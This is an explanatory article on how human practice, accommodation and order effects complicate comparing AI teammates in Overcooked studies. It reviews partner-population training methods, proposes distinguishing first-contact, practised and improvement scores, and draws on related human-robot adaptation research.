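# Human learning and order effects in repeated trials with AI teammates

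## Overcooked studies with human players and why practice matters in them

Overcooked is a cooperative cooking game that AI researchers use to test how well a computer-controlled player, or agent, works with people. A person and an agent share a kitchen for a few minutes or less and earn one joint score. Researchers compare agents by these scores. But people get better at the game during the study and get used to each partner, so part of the difference between two agents' scores may come from the person's learning.

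### The game

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, simplified the commercial video game Overcooked to the task of making and serving onion soup. Two cooks share a small grid. On each time step, a cook can move in one of four directions, stay put, or use the square in front of it, for instance to take an onion. The pair puts three onions in a pot, waits 20 steps for the soup to cook, pours it into a dish and carries it to a serving counter. Each soup served earns the team 20 points. Onions and dishes never run out, so time limits the score. Both cooks can see the whole kitchen, so coordination problems come only from the partner's behaviour, as *Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) notes.

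An episode is one game of fixed length. Carroll and colleagues used episodes of 400 steps. Many later studies used 400 or 600, according to *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), which used 2,400 itself. The duration of a step also varies between studies. Those 2,400 steps took four minutes, while Strouse, McKee and colleagues ran 300-step episodes with people that took one minute, in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021). Participants in the 2021 study therefore had twice as long to think about each step.

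A kitchen's layout stays the same throughout an episode and largely determines what sort of teamwork works best. Carroll and colleagues designed five layouts. Cramped Room is so small that the cooks keep bumping into each other. In Asymmetric Advantages, one cook is better placed to fill pots and the other to deliver. Coordination Ring is a loop, and the cooks need to agree on a direction. Forced Coordination puts the cooks in separate areas, where neither can serve a soup alone. In Counter Circuit, passing onions across the middle counter works better than carrying them around it, but new players may not see this at once.

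Overcooked scores are coarse. In *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023) paired agents with a model of human play on Counter Circuit, and the better agents scored about 95 to 110 points, or roughly five soups. One more soup would raise that score by about a fifth, and a participant could plausibly deliver it just by no longer wasting steps.

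### Training an agent for partners it has never met

Self-play trains an agent by having it practise with copies of itself. This works well in competitive games, where an opponent's mistake can only help. In a shared kitchen, a partner's mistake hurts both players, and much of what looks like a mistake is only a different habit. For example, two cooks who meet in a corridor can both keep left or both keep right. Researchers call an arbitrary rule like this, which works as long as both players follow it, a convention. An agent trained by self-play has encountered only its own conventions. On the Asymmetric Advantages layout, Carroll and colleagues saw self-play agents that used only the top pot and waited for the person to deliver from it while the person was busy filling the bottom one.

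Zero-shot coordination is the ability to work well with a partner never met in training, with no further training. A common route to it has two stages, which Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, lay out plainly. First, researchers build a partner population, a set of simulated cooks P₁, …, Pₙ. Then they train one agent A to do as well as possible with all of them on average. If J(A, P) is the expected team score when A plays with P, the second stage looks for the A that maximises

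[J(A, P₁) + J(A, P₂) + … + J(A, Pₙ)] / n.

Only A learns in this stage. If the partners all cook the same way, training with them is not much better for A than self-play. Researchers are therefore interested in diversity objectives, which are training rules meant to make the practice partners behave differently from one another. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) describes population training as still a major line of work. Four population training methods recur in the human studies.

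For Fictitious Co-Play (FCP), Strouse and colleagues trained 32 self-play agents from different random seeds and saved three copies (checkpoints) of each: untrained, halfway to its final reward, and fully trained. Agents trained from different seeds tend to settle on different conventions, and the early checkpoints stand in for weak players.

*Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2021) introduces MEP, which adds a bonus for variety to the reward used to train a population of partners. MEP averages the whole population's action probabilities in each situation and gives a partner a larger bonus for actions that are unlikely under this average. If every partner would turn left at some corner, turning right earns the larger bonus. The final agent also trains more often with the partners that are hardest for it to coordinate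 with.

Hidden-Utility Self-Play (HSP), from Yu and colleagues, gives some partners randomly chosen weights on events such as picking up a tomato, and trains them to pursue those preferences instead of the score. In the motivating example, a kitchen has two recipes and onion soup is quicker. All the FCP partners learned to cook onions, and the agent trained with them kept adding onions to the pot even when its partner preferred tomatoes. With a scripted partner that only loaded tomatoes, the FCP agent averaged 15.6 points and the HSP agent 277.9.

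*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) proposes CoMeDi, which counts two conventions as different when players who follow them score badly together. As a side effect, rewarding low joint scores teaches partners to use a secret handshake, such as setting down a plate in an odd place, and to sabotage the game whenever the other cook fails to respond. To discourage this, CoMeDi uses mixed-play, in which some practice games begin with a mix of own-team and other-team moves and then switch to ordinary teamwork without warning. A partner that sabotages the game after a failed handshake therefore loses points itself.

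These rules measure diversity in quite different ways. Sarkar and colleagues object to measures based on actions, because these count two cooks who split the work identically but walk different routes as diverse, even though they are perfectly compatible. MEP's bonus seems open to the same objection, since it also depends only on action probabilities.

### When more diversity did worse

In a recent study, extra diversity did not improve the final agent. In the workshop paper *On the Interplay of Training Population Diversity, Theory of Mind, and Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hedayatian, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) built a population by quality diversity (QD) search, which sorts teams by how often they pick up onions, pick up dishes and load pots, and keeps the best team for each combination. They then trained one agent on this population and others on populations built with FCP, MEP, HSP and TrajeDi,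 a method that rewards partners for producing different sequences of play. Every agent played with the same unseen simulated partners on six layouts.

| Population | Spread of sub-tasks | Variance in skill | Zero-shot score |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCP | 7.46 | 16.36 | 0.38 |
| MEP | 6.65 | 16.97 | 0.47 |
| TrajeDi | 7.24 | 16.24 | 0.46 |
| HSP | 8.61 | 14.32 | 0.51 |
| QD | 10.34 | 4.77 | 0.24 |

The population with the widest spread of behaviour produced the worst agent. Across the five populations, the rank correlation between sub-task spread and zero-shot score was −0.4. But five points are very few, and without the QD row the correlation is +0.2.

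The QD partners were also much more alike in skill than the others, which may be the real reason for the low score. When Strouse and colleagues left the early checkpoints out of FCP, deliveries with a model of human play fell from 10.6 to 4.7 an episode, so variety in skill can matter a great deal. The test partners came from a benchmark that trains them much as HSP trains its own, which may have helped HSP to first place. The experiment is good evidence against the assumption that more behavioural diversity reliably gives better coordination. No people took part, so it doesn't show which kind of diversity would help with people.

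Hedayatian and colleagues also swapped the partner halfway through an episode. An agent that had been adapting to its partner should perform worse after the swap. Only the HSP agent did, which suggests that the QD agent had stopped adapting to its partner. Ni and colleagues describe this as a general risk of training one agent on a varied population, because the agent may settle into a static style that works tolerably with everybody. A person playing with such an agent has to do most of the adjusting.

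### Why the final test needs people

The usual stand-in for a person is a human proxy, a model trained to imitate recorded human play. Carroll and colleagues gathered about 16 games between pairs of people for each layout and split them into two sets. They trained a network on each set to predict the player's next action from the current state of the kitchen, then used one network as a practice partner and the other in place of the person in the test.

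Proxies take little effort to run, and Strouse and colleagues used one, along with other held-out simulated partners, to choose which agents to test with people. But Yu and colleagues found that their proxies' games covered only a narrow part of the range of games that people played.

The second shortcoming matters more here. Carroll and colleagues' proxy acts on the current state alone and its parameters never change, so apart from chance, it plays its hundredth episode with an agent the same way as its first. The partners in an FCP population do not learn either. HSP's theory has a similar limit, since Yu and colleagues prove only that hidden preferences can reproduce any non-adaptive human strategy. An unchanging partner helps with measurement, because when two agents score differently with it, the partner's learning cannot be the reason. But neither the training nor the simulated test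 includes anything like a participant who is learning how the agent behaves.

In Cramped Room, the self-play agents of Carroll and colleagues kept to one route to the serving counter even when a person was in the way, and people learned to stand somewhere else. The advantage of the agent trained with a human model was smaller with real people than with the human proxy. Carroll and colleagues guess that this is because people learn to work around their partners, which helps most with agents whose habits are rigid and opaque. If they are right, the gap between a rigid agent and a flexible one may depend on how long the person has practiced with each, which complicates comparisons of diversity objectives. Sarkar and colleagues thought it infeasible to build an artificial set of human-like test partners for Overcooked, partly because people adapt to their partners, so they recruited 25 people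 instead.

### What changes in a participant during a session

At least four things change while a participant plays.

The first is skill with the controls and the rules. Beginners face the wrong way, press the wrong key and forget to fetch a dish. Most improvement in this skill helps with any partner.

Players learn the layout separately. A player who discovers the counter trick in Counter Circuit can try it with every later agent in that kitchen, but the trick is little help in Cramped Room.

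Participants also adjust to the particular agent. They learn which pot it usually uses, which way it walks around the ring and whether it gives way. This knowledge may not help them with another agent, and may even make them play worse.

Finally, people get tired or bored, which can lower scores while everything else raises them, so flat scores can hide a good deal of change. *CooT* (2025) describes a study of 32 rounds per person that compared only four agents, to limit fatigue. Flat scores can also hide learning because a capable agent may do so much of the cooking that the person's improvement barely shows, a problem raised in *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026).

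A few terms distinguish these changes. They can be illustrated with a participant who plays three episodes in Coordination Ring with agent A and then three with agent B.

Position is where an episode falls in the session, and exposure is how many episodes the participant has already played with the current agent. The first episode with agent B has position 4 and exposure 0. Position can increase while exposure does not. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026), 73 people each played one 200-step episode with each of six agents, so position ran from 1 to 6 and exposure was always 0. In the *CooT* study, participants played eight rounds in a row with each of four agents, so exposure rose from 0 to 7 with each agent.

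A practice effect is a change in score that comes from the participant getting better at the game, regardless of partner. By position 4, our participant no longer fumbles with the dishes, so with A, B or any other partner they would score higher than they would have at position 1.

Accommodation is the person's adjustment to one particular agent's habits. A always walks clockwise, so by the third episode the participant walks clockwise too.

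Carryover occurs when an earlier agent affects how people play with or rate a later one. Suppose a participant learns to circle clockwise with agent A, then plays with agent B, which goes anticlockwise. The participant keeps circling clockwise out of habit and repeatedly runs into B, which lowers B's first score. The participant may also rate B as clumsy because A seemed so smooth. An order effect is any change in a result caused by the order in which people meet the agents, and carryover is one source of it.

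Practice alone can make one agent look better than an identical one. Suppose agent B is an exact copy of agent A, and a participant scores 40, 60 and 80 with A, then 80, 100 and 120 with B. The averages are 60 and 100, so B appears better by two soups per episode.

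## Deciding which score the study should compare

When agents A and B are copies of the same program, any difference between their scores is an error. Usually the agents differ, and the right answer is less obvious because people may do better with one agent in the first minute and with the other 15 minutes later. A single average over the session mixes these two results in proportions that depend on the session's length.

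### Three quantities

Let S(k) be the expected team score in a person's k-th episode with an agent. Exposure is then k − 1.

The **first-contact score** is S(1), the expected score in a person's first episode with the agent. Zero-shot claims are about this score. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) gives a simple example. Two players each choose one of ten levers and earn points only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and one is worth 0.9. Self-play agents earned the full point with their training partners but failed entirely with agents from other training runs, which had settled on other levers. Agents trained with the paper's method chose the 0.9 lever, the only one with a unique value, and earned 0.9 with agents from other runs too.

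Researchers differ on how much an agent may adapt in a zero-shot test. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) lets agents adapt to each other, but only within the test episode. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) is stricter and does not let an agent change its policy for an unseen partner at all. Both rules restrict only the agent, so a human partner can still remember earlier episodes. A frozen agent meets the stricter rule even in its twentieth episode with the same person, who by then knows it well. Calling that episode "zero-shot" is technically defensible, but most readers will take the term to mean that the agent copes with strangers, which only the first episode tests.

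Even a first-contact score depends on the length of the episode. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* comes close to a pure first-contact design, since people played a single short episode with each agent, in random order, after a tutorial. In *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies*, 119 people also played once with each of three agents, but each game lasted four minutes, which is long enough for a person to learn a lot about a partner.

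The **practised score** is S(k) for a chosen episode k, such as the eighth. It suits a claim about an agent that people will use every day. The claim has to state k, since "after practice" could mean two episodes or two hundred. *On-the-fly Strategy Adaptation for ad-hoc Agent Coordination* (2022) does this for pairs of agents in the card game Hanabi, labelling its "k-shot" results by the number of games, k, that an agent plays with the same partner.

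The **rate of improvement** is how quickly S(k) rises. It supports a claim that the person and agent adapt to each other well. Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026) used it alongside the average in *NestRL*. Their 25 participants played a version of Overcooked in which the team must agree on one of three recipes without talking. Each participant played two five-episode rounds with each of two agents. Teams with the NestRL agent delivered a dish in 79.6% of episodes, compared with 52.0% for teams with PACE, the comparison agent. The researchers also fitted a slope to each participant's five episodes. Success with NestRL rose during a round while success with PACE stayed flat, and the slopes differed significantly (p = 0.008).

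A slope is hard to interpret without the starting score. A team has a lot of room to improve if the person finds the agent baffling at first, but almost none if the agent succeeds in nearly every episode from the start. The slope also describes the team's performance, so it may be steep because the agent adjusted, the person adjusted, or both.

Many studies compare none of these three quantities, because they average over several exposures. In *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026), whose full title refers to zero-shot teaming, each participant played three games with an agent, one on each of three layouts, before moving to the next agent. Only the first of those games was a first contact. Strouse and colleagues also made a zero-shot claim but averaged over 20 episodes per person. They drew four different agents for each of five layouts, so a participant could meet agents trained by the same method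 on every layout.

### An invented example in which the ranking reverses

One participant in Strouse and colleagues' study wrote that it took "quite some time to figure out what strategy works best for us" with some partners but was almost instant with others. Two hypothetical agents can represent these two kinds of partner.

Agent A always takes the same route and uses the same pot, so new partners get in its way until they learn its habits and can plan around them. Agent B moves aside for the person and fills whichever pot they are neglecting, so new partners do well with it immediately and have little more to learn.

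Suppose that participants already know the game, so that practice effects are out of the picture and only accommodation is left. Let the expected number of dishes served in the k-th episode with an agent be

S(k) = q + h(1 − r^(k−1)).

Here q is the first-contact score, h is the most that accommodation can add, and r controls how fast the score rises toward q + h. With r = 0.5, each episode closes half of the remaining gap. Agent A has q = 4 and h = 4, and Agent B has q = 6 and h = 1. These numbers are made up. Real scores are much noisier and sometimes hardly rise, as in the 20 episodes of *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium*.

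| Episode | Agent A | Agent B | B's lead in this episode | B's lead on the mean so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 6.00 | +2.00 | +2.00 |
| 2 | 6.00 | 6.50 | +0.50 | +1.25 |
| 3 | 7.00 | 6.75 | −0.25 | +0.75 |
| 4 | 7.50 | 6.88 | −0.62 | +0.41 |
| 5 | 7.75 | 6.94 | −0.81 | +0.16 |
| 6 | 7.88 | 6.97 | −0.91 | −0.02 |
| 7 | 7.94 | 6.98 | −0.95 | −0.15 |
| 8 | 7.97 | 6.99 | −0.98 | −0.25 |

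B leads by two dishes in the first episode. A researcher who gives every participant four episodes with each agent and compares the means will find B ahead by 0.41. Another researcher, who runs eight episodes with the same agents and the same kind of participants, will find A ahead by 0.25. Both calculations are correct, and the ranking reverses because the researchers chose different numbers of episodes.

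For the ranking to reverse, one agent must start behind and then gain enough more from accommodation than the other to overtake it. Agent A overtakes B if h for A minus h for B exceeds q for B minus q for A. Here the difference in h is 3 and the difference in q is 2, so A overtakes. If A's h were 2.5, people would never do as well with A as with B, however long they practised.

People gain more dishes per episode with A over the first five episodes, where a fitted straight line rises by 0.90 dishes per episode for A and about 0.23 for B. But r is the same for both agents, so people get halfway to their best score equally soon with either. A study that reports "faster improvement" should specify whether it means more dishes gained per episode or fewer episodes needed to level off.

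Crossing curves also occur in real data. *The Design and Evaluation of a High-Performance Soft Keyboard* (MacKenzie and Zhang, 1999) compared an on-screen QWERTY keyboard with a new layout called OPTI. Five people used both in 20 sessions of 45 minutes. At first they typed 28 words per minute on QWERTY and 17 on OPTI. OPTI overtook QWERTY around the tenth session, and by the end they typed about 44 words per minute on OPTI and 40 on QWERTY. Over all 20 sessions, the overall difference between the keyboards was not significant, but the interaction between keyboard and session was very large. If the study had stopped after five sessions, it would have favored QWERTY. The comparison with Overcooked isn't exact, because these people had used QWERTY for years, whereas participants in an Overcooked study are new to both agents.

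A cleverer summary does not avoid the problem. Nekoei, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Few-shot Coordination*, proposed adaptation regret for agents that keep learning while they play Hanabi with a fixed partner. Over T episodes it is

T·C* − E[C₁ + C₂ + … + C_T],

where C* is the best score possible with that partner and C_t is the score in episode t. Regret is the total number of points lost while the learner gets used to its partner. If C* is the same for every agent compared, however, ranking them by regret is the same as ranking them by their mean score, and the winner in the example would still change between four episodes and eight.

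Nekoei and colleagues warn that regret alone can mislead when the starting score is very low or very high, so they also plot scores at chosen points. In one test, two learning methods started with equal scores, but the one that was ahead after 20,000 steps of adaptation was behind after 200,000.

### What a long session measures

As k grows, r^(k−1) shrinks towards zero and S(k) approaches q + h, which is 8 dishes for A and 7 for B. After enough practice, the score no longer depends on how the total is split between q and h. An agent with q = 0 and h = 8 has the same limit as A, even though someone working with it for the first time would serve no dishes.

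The limit is the score a person can reach by adapting to the agent, so it is poor evidence of whether the agent fits people. In the lever game, suppose a person plays repeatedly with a self-play agent that always pulls the seventh lever. The person guesses wrong in the first round, sees what the agent did, and pulls the seventh lever from then on. After n rounds the average score is (n − 1)/n, which is above 0.9 once n is more than 10. In a study of 11 rounds, the self-play agent would beat an agent that pulled the 0.9 lever with the person from the first round, even though the self-play agent never adjusted to the person.

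This matters a good deal for diversity objectives, because they are meant to raise q. Strouse and colleagues kept the practice partners' parameters fixed so that the FCP agent would have to learn to adapt to its partners, since they would not adapt to it. If researchers compare such an agent with a rigid one only after long practice, the person can do the adapting that the FCP agent was trained to do, which raises the rigid agent's score.

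An agent still deserves credit for a high score after practice, because people can't learn to work well with every partner. Another participant in the same study described partners so chaotic that there was no way to adapt to them. People can reach 8 dishes with A because it cooks competently and behaves the same way every time.

### The objection that practised play is what matters

Somebody who will work with an agent for months has little reason to care about the first minute. In the example, a person who plays six or more episodes will serve more dishes in total with A, so an employer who chose by first-contact score would buy the wrong agent. Nekoei and colleagues argue that in a complex task there may be no strategy that suits every new partner immediately, so an agent's improvement after the first meeting matters as well.

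The objection is right about agents that people use for months, but the first-contact score is worth keeping even for those. People may give up before practice improves their scores. MacKenzie and Zhang (2001), in *An Empirical Investigation of the Novice Experience With Soft Keyboards*, argue that an expert's typing speed may not matter if a frustrating start puts consumers off. Updates can also undo accommodation. When a developer replaces A with a retrained version that has different habits, its users may drop back to about 4 dishes and have to learn again. If that happened every five episodes and no learning carried over, B would remain the better choice indefinitely.

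According to the 2001 keyboard paper, typical studies, with 30 to 60 minutes of data collection, measure neither experts nor first-time users. Overcooked sessions are about as long. The median was 34 minutes in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, and the whole session took about an hour in *Beyond Partner Diversity*. Participants divided that time among several agents, so even by the eighth short episode with an agent, they have had much less practice than a daily user would. A researcher who wants to make claims about daily use probably needs participants to return on other days.

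Studies also need to measure first-use performance directly. To keep typists from learning a keyboard, MacKenzie and Zhang rearranged its letters after every tap. People typed about 5.4 words per minute, well below the 8.9 that an earlier model had predicted for novices. A rough equivalent in Overcooked would be giving participants a different trained copy of the agent in each episode, although copies from one training method may behave in similar ways.

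The sensible answer to the objection is to report each agent's mean score separately for participants' first episode with it, their second, and so on. This takes no extra data if participants already play several episodes with each agent. Readers interested in people new to an agent can look at the first score, and those interested in regular users can look at the last, provided that playing with earlier agents has not distorted play with later ones. The scores also show whether a different agent would have scored highest if the study had stopped sooner.

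### Writing the choice down

Researchers should fix the quantity in writing before they collect any data. Someone who has already seen the scores from A and B can pick four episodes or eight and get either winner. Statisticians call a quantity specified in this way an estimand. For a zero-shot claim about the two agents, it might read:

> The study estimates the difference between B and A in the expected number of dishes served in a person's first episode with each agent. Each episode lasts 400 steps (80 seconds) on Coordination Ring. Participants are adults who have completed the tutorial. The study averages the result over eight trained copies of each agent.

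Each detail rules out a different interpretation of the result. The tutorial, for instance, sets how much people know about the game when they start. Averaging over copies makes the result reflect the training method rather than a single copy, which may have picked up unusually convenient habits. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* did this by drawing one of eight copies at random for each participant and method.

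A claim about regular use should include the episode that matches the intended use, such as the eighth instead of the first, the time between episodes, and whether the agent keeps any memory from one episode to the next. A claim about improvement should include the range of episodes and the unit, for instance dishes gained per episode from the first to the fifth.

A mean over several episodes is a reasonable choice when people will play that many. In the example, the mean over eight games shows which agent is better for someone who plays eight games and then stops. The plan should give this reason for choosing eight, because otherwise the number reflects only scheduling.

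If the study reports both first-contact and practised scores, the researchers should state in the plan which score decides the main conclusion and what they will conclude if the two disagree. For A and B, they could write that B is the better partner on first contact and A is better from the third episode on.

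## How people change over repeated episodes and what that does to the comparison

Scores may stay flat for a whole session instead of rising as they do in the example of agents A and B. Flat scores can have several causes, which affect a comparison of agents differently.

### Twenty episodes with one partner

In *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (April 2026), McDonald and Gonzalez had people play 20 episodes in a row in Cramped Room with the same partner. The paper mainly introduces software for running such experiments in a web browser, and they present the experiment as a demonstration, not a definitive psychological study. It is still useful here because they report scores for each episode.

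McDonald and Gonzalez recruited 29 people to play with a frozen agent and 40 to play in human pairs. After they excluded participants who were almost entirely inactive or who left the web page for most of an episode, 23 people with the agent and 18 human pairs remained. The agent had learned by self-play and delivered about 7.5 dishes per episode with a copy of itself. Participants in the agent group sat in a simulated waiting room before playing, and a questionnaire at the end asked whether they thought their partner was a human or an AI.

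The human pairs improved steadily. The teams with the agent scored well below 7.5 dishes and showed no statistically significant change in score over the 20 episodes. But the people in these teams delivered a growing share of the dishes as the session went on.

McDonald and Gonzalez think people probably kept learning and that the agent's skill masked it. The agent can do most of the task alone, so the team's score hardly changes when the person gets better. Two people working together have to work out a shared strategy from scratch, and their scores rise as they do.

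A toy calculation shows how masking would distort a comparison of two agents. Suppose a kitchen can produce at most *C* dishes per episode, and the agent does enough work for *a* dishes and the person enough for *h*. The team's score is then min(*C*, *a* + *h*). Let *C* be 6 and suppose practice raises *h* from 1 to 3 during the session.

| Agent | Score when h = 1 | Score when h = 3 |
|---|---|---|
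| Strong agent (a = 5) | 6 | 6 |
| Weak agent (a = 2) | 3 | 5 |

The strong agent's lead falls from three dishes to one, although neither agent has changed. A researcher will find a larger difference between the agents when testing beginners than when testing practised players.

Masking is a plausible explanation of the Cramped Room result, but the data don't establish it. If the kitchen's limit had been holding scores down, people paired with the agent should have scored about as well as the agent did with a copy of itself. They scored much lower, so a person who learned to play like the agent could have raised the score a lot. Masking could still have happened if the limit is lower when one player is a person, perhaps because the agent, like the self-play agents of Carroll and colleagues, never learned to move out of a partner's way.

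The contrast with the human pairs is also weaker evidence than it looks. A human pair contains two beginners. If practice adds one dish per person, the pair gains two dishes and the team with the agent gains one, even if nothing masks the person's learning. A study of 23 people could easily miss a one-dish gain. McDonald and Gonzalez also recruited the two groups separately instead of assigning people at random.

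Pay may have played a part too. Participants earned a bonus of $0.03 per dish, up to $1.50, or 50 dishes. A team averaging five dishes an episode would reach the cap after ten episodes, and the person would then have no financial reason to improve. The human pairs had the same cap and improved anyway, so pay can only be part of the explanation.

The growing share of deliveries shows that people changed how they played, but not that they became more skilful. Delivering is only the last step in making a soup, and McDonald and Gonzalez suggest that people prefer it to putting onions in the pot. A participant who leaves the pot to the agent and takes over the deliveries may have learned what the agent does, or may just like delivering more. A researcher who looked only at the team's score would have seen no change over the 20 episodes.

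Flat performance across episodes can also mean that people learned little. McDonald and Gonzalez repeated the procedure with Slime Volleyball, a simple video game in which two players try to keep a ball from landing on their own side of the court. After exclusions, 20 people played 30 single-point episodes against an agent, and 11 pairs of people played each other. Because one player's gain is the other's loss, the researchers measured skill by how long an episode lasted. Episode length increased little or not at all in either group. Episodes were longer against the agent than between two people because the agent reliably returned the ball. Thirty points gave players little practice, and McDonald and Gonzalez attribute the lack of improvement to the difficulty of the game, which needs precise timing and has unintuitive physics.

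The score curves were flat in both games, probably for different reasons. In Cramped Room, people changed their behaviour without changing the team's score, while in Slime Volleyball there was little sign of improvement.

The same people can also improve with one agent and not with another, as they did with NestRL and PACE in the study by Biswas and colleagues. How much a person's learning affects the score therefore seems to depend on the agent, which complicates comparing two agents by their average scores.

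### People adapting to other machine partners

People also adjust to AI teammates outside Overcooked. Flathmann and McNeese (2022), in *Understanding the Criticality of Human Adaptation when Designing Human-Centered AI Teammates*, ran a mixed-methods experiment with 60 people and report that people actively adapt around their AI teammates even when those teammates change. They wrote for designers, who often try to make the AI adapt to the person and forget how readily the person adapts to the AI. Within-subject studies change the teammate on purpose, so participants will probably start adjusting again each time, and every agent's score will include some of that adjustment.

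Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues (2017), in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, measured how much a team can gain from what the person learns about a robot. A person and a robot cleared a table three times, and the team earned one point for each object placed in a bin. Participants did not know that the farther of two bottles was too heavy for the robot to lift when full of water. If the robot went for both bottles and the person had not emptied the farther one, the robot stopped and the team scored 0. If the person had emptied it and moved a bin out of the robot's way, the team scored 4. The robot could also take only the nearer bottle, which earned 1 point if the person did not move the bin, but then the person learned nothing about the heavy bottle.

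The researchers compared two robots that planned ahead with different models of human learning. In one model, people learn only about the action they have just seen, with a probability of 0.9 each time. The robot with this model went for both bottles in the first round and failed on purpose. In the other model, seeing any one action could teach a person about all of them. The robot with that model took the nearer bottle in the first round and went for both after that.

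Suppose that the first model is right about people. The expected scores are then as follows.

| Robot | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails on purpose first | 0 | 3.60 | 3.96 | 7.56 |
| Takes the nearer bottle first | 1 | 0 | 3.60 | 4.60 |

The cautious robot had earned more than the robot that failed first after one round, but it was far behind after three. Sixty people each worked with one version of the robot. The robot that failed first earned 42% more in total than the cautious one when it had to infer from people's actions whether they had learned, and 52% more when the experimenter asked people after each round whether they had learned and entered their answers. The difference between the two robots was significant (p < 0.001).

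Real participants did not follow the model exactly. With the robot that failed first, 73% had learned to empty the bottle by the second round, fewer than the expected 90%, and everyone had by the third. Three of the 11 people in one group had time to spare in the first round and emptied it without knowing they needed to, so that robot's first round went better than planned. The experimenter also helped participants by telling them when the robot had failed and briefly explaining how the force on its motors depends on distance. Participants in Overcooked studies get no such explanation of their agent's habits, so they may well take longer to discover them.

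The model also sheds light on the smooth curves of the A and B example. Let C be the team's score before the person has learned how to respond to a certain action, and R the score afterwards. If the person learns with probability α each time the robot performs the action, the expected score in round k is

C + (R − C)(1 − (1 − α)^(k−1)).

This is the formula for S(k) again, with q = C, h = R − C and r = 1 − α. But here each person jumps from C to R in one step, and the average rises smoothly only because people jump at different times. Scores with an agent that people have to figure out may therefore vary widely in the early episodes, so the average from a small sample can be misleading.

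Nikolaidis and colleagues also simulated the two kinds of planning on many randomly generated tasks. The robot with the better model of human learning kept its advantage over a wide range of session lengths, but the advantage shrank when the number of rounds was very large. By then the simulated people had learned everything they needed from either robot, so a difficult start was again harder to see in the results.

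Some people never make the discovery. In *Becoming Team Members*, van Zoelen, van den Bosch and Neerincx (2021) recruited 24 people to free a simulated earthquake victim from under a rock pile with a robot that was also learning. The robot could lift or break large rocks, and the person could move only small ones but had a better idea of which rocks would fall. Each person played five runs of one scene and then three of a harder one.

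The researchers identified 23 patterns of interaction from recordings and interviews. Five were stable ways of working, such as alternating between acting and waiting for the robot. The other 18 were sudden adaptations, for instance when a person realised what the robot could do or began to copy it. The researchers also classified 21 of the participants by how they had adapted over the whole session. Six had learned to balance acting and waiting, seven guided the robot by waiting on top of the rocks they wanted it to lift or break, and eight had not adapted to the robot at all.

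If Overcooked players vary as much as this, an average score will combine people who have learned to work around an agent with people who never will. Two agents could then have the same average even if one suits everybody moderately well, while the other suits those who have learned to work around it and frustrates the rest.

Van Zoelen and colleagues also asked participants after each run how fluent the collaboration felt. Ratings started fairly high, dropped in the second and third runs, and recovered in the fourth and fifth. They dropped again when the harder scene began and then rose. The first drop probably had little to do with the participants' learning, because the robot was programmed to try three routines in turn during the first three runs, and the first routine was the easiest to work with. Every participant met the routines in that order, so the effects of practice cannot be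 separated from those of the routines. More broadly, the researchers acknowledge that they could not determine which parts of the team's behaviour came from the person, the robot or the interaction between them.

Freezing the agent removes part of this problem because its parameters stay the same from the first episode to the tenth. An agent that keeps adjusting can also change what people learn to do. In *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game*, Isa, Wu and colleagues (2024) had groups of 30 people play a game with a computer mouse. People's choices settled at different points depending on how fast the AI adjusted its own choices.

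Asking participants whether they adapted is not enough, because many adaptations are subtle and unconscious (van Zoelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2021, *Identifying Interaction Patterns of Tangible Co-Adaptations in Human-Robot Team Behaviors*).

### An agent that always went the same way round

A comparison of Overcooked agents in *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) probably shows this kind of adjustment. Li, Zhang and colleagues tested their own method, COLE, which builds a population one agent at a time. Each new agent trains mostly with the earlier ones that are hardest to cooperate with.

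The analysis included 130 students, of whom 70 had never played the commercial Overcooked game. Each played ten one-minute games, one with COLE and one with a rival method on each of the five standard layouts. The rival stayed the same throughout the session. The researchers drew it at random for each participant from self-play, FCP, MEP and population-based training (PBT), in which agents practise with one another without a diversity objective to keep them different. Participants knew the agents only by the colour of their hats.

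The order of the two agents was random on each layout, so on average neither agent had more practised partners. But the layouts always came in the same order: Cramped Room, Asymmetric Advantages, Coordination Ring, Forced Coordination, Counter Circuit. Li and colleagues therefore did not compare scores across layouts. They do describe COLE as clearly ahead on Asymmetric Advantages, Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, and note that cooperation matters most on these layouts. However, the last two were also the last that anyone played, when participants had more practice and had already played three games with COLE's agents. Because the order was fixed, we cannot tell whether COLE did better on those two because they demand cooperation or because people had learned how COLE plays.

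The bonus could also have created an order effect. Participants earned an extra 5 yuan on a layout if they reached a target score with either agent. Someone who reached it in the first game had nothing more to earn in the second, and may have tried less hard. If participants reached the target more often with COLE than with its rivals, this would have lowered the rivals' scores more than COLE's.

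On Coordination Ring, MEP slightly beat COLE in both score and ratings. Li and colleagues saw in the recorded games that MEP always went counterclockwise round the loop. They report that people easily adapted by going the other way. COLE changed its route to suit the situation, which made it harder to predict and led to more conflicts with the person.

If this reading is right, MEP scored high partly because people accommodated it. They noticed what it was doing and planned around it, so it did not need to adapt to them. Each participant played only one game with MEP on this layout, and seeing MEP in other kitchens would have told them little about which way it goes round a ring. They must therefore have learned its route in less than a minute. Even a score from the first episode can include the effect of accommodation, if the agent is simple enough to predict.

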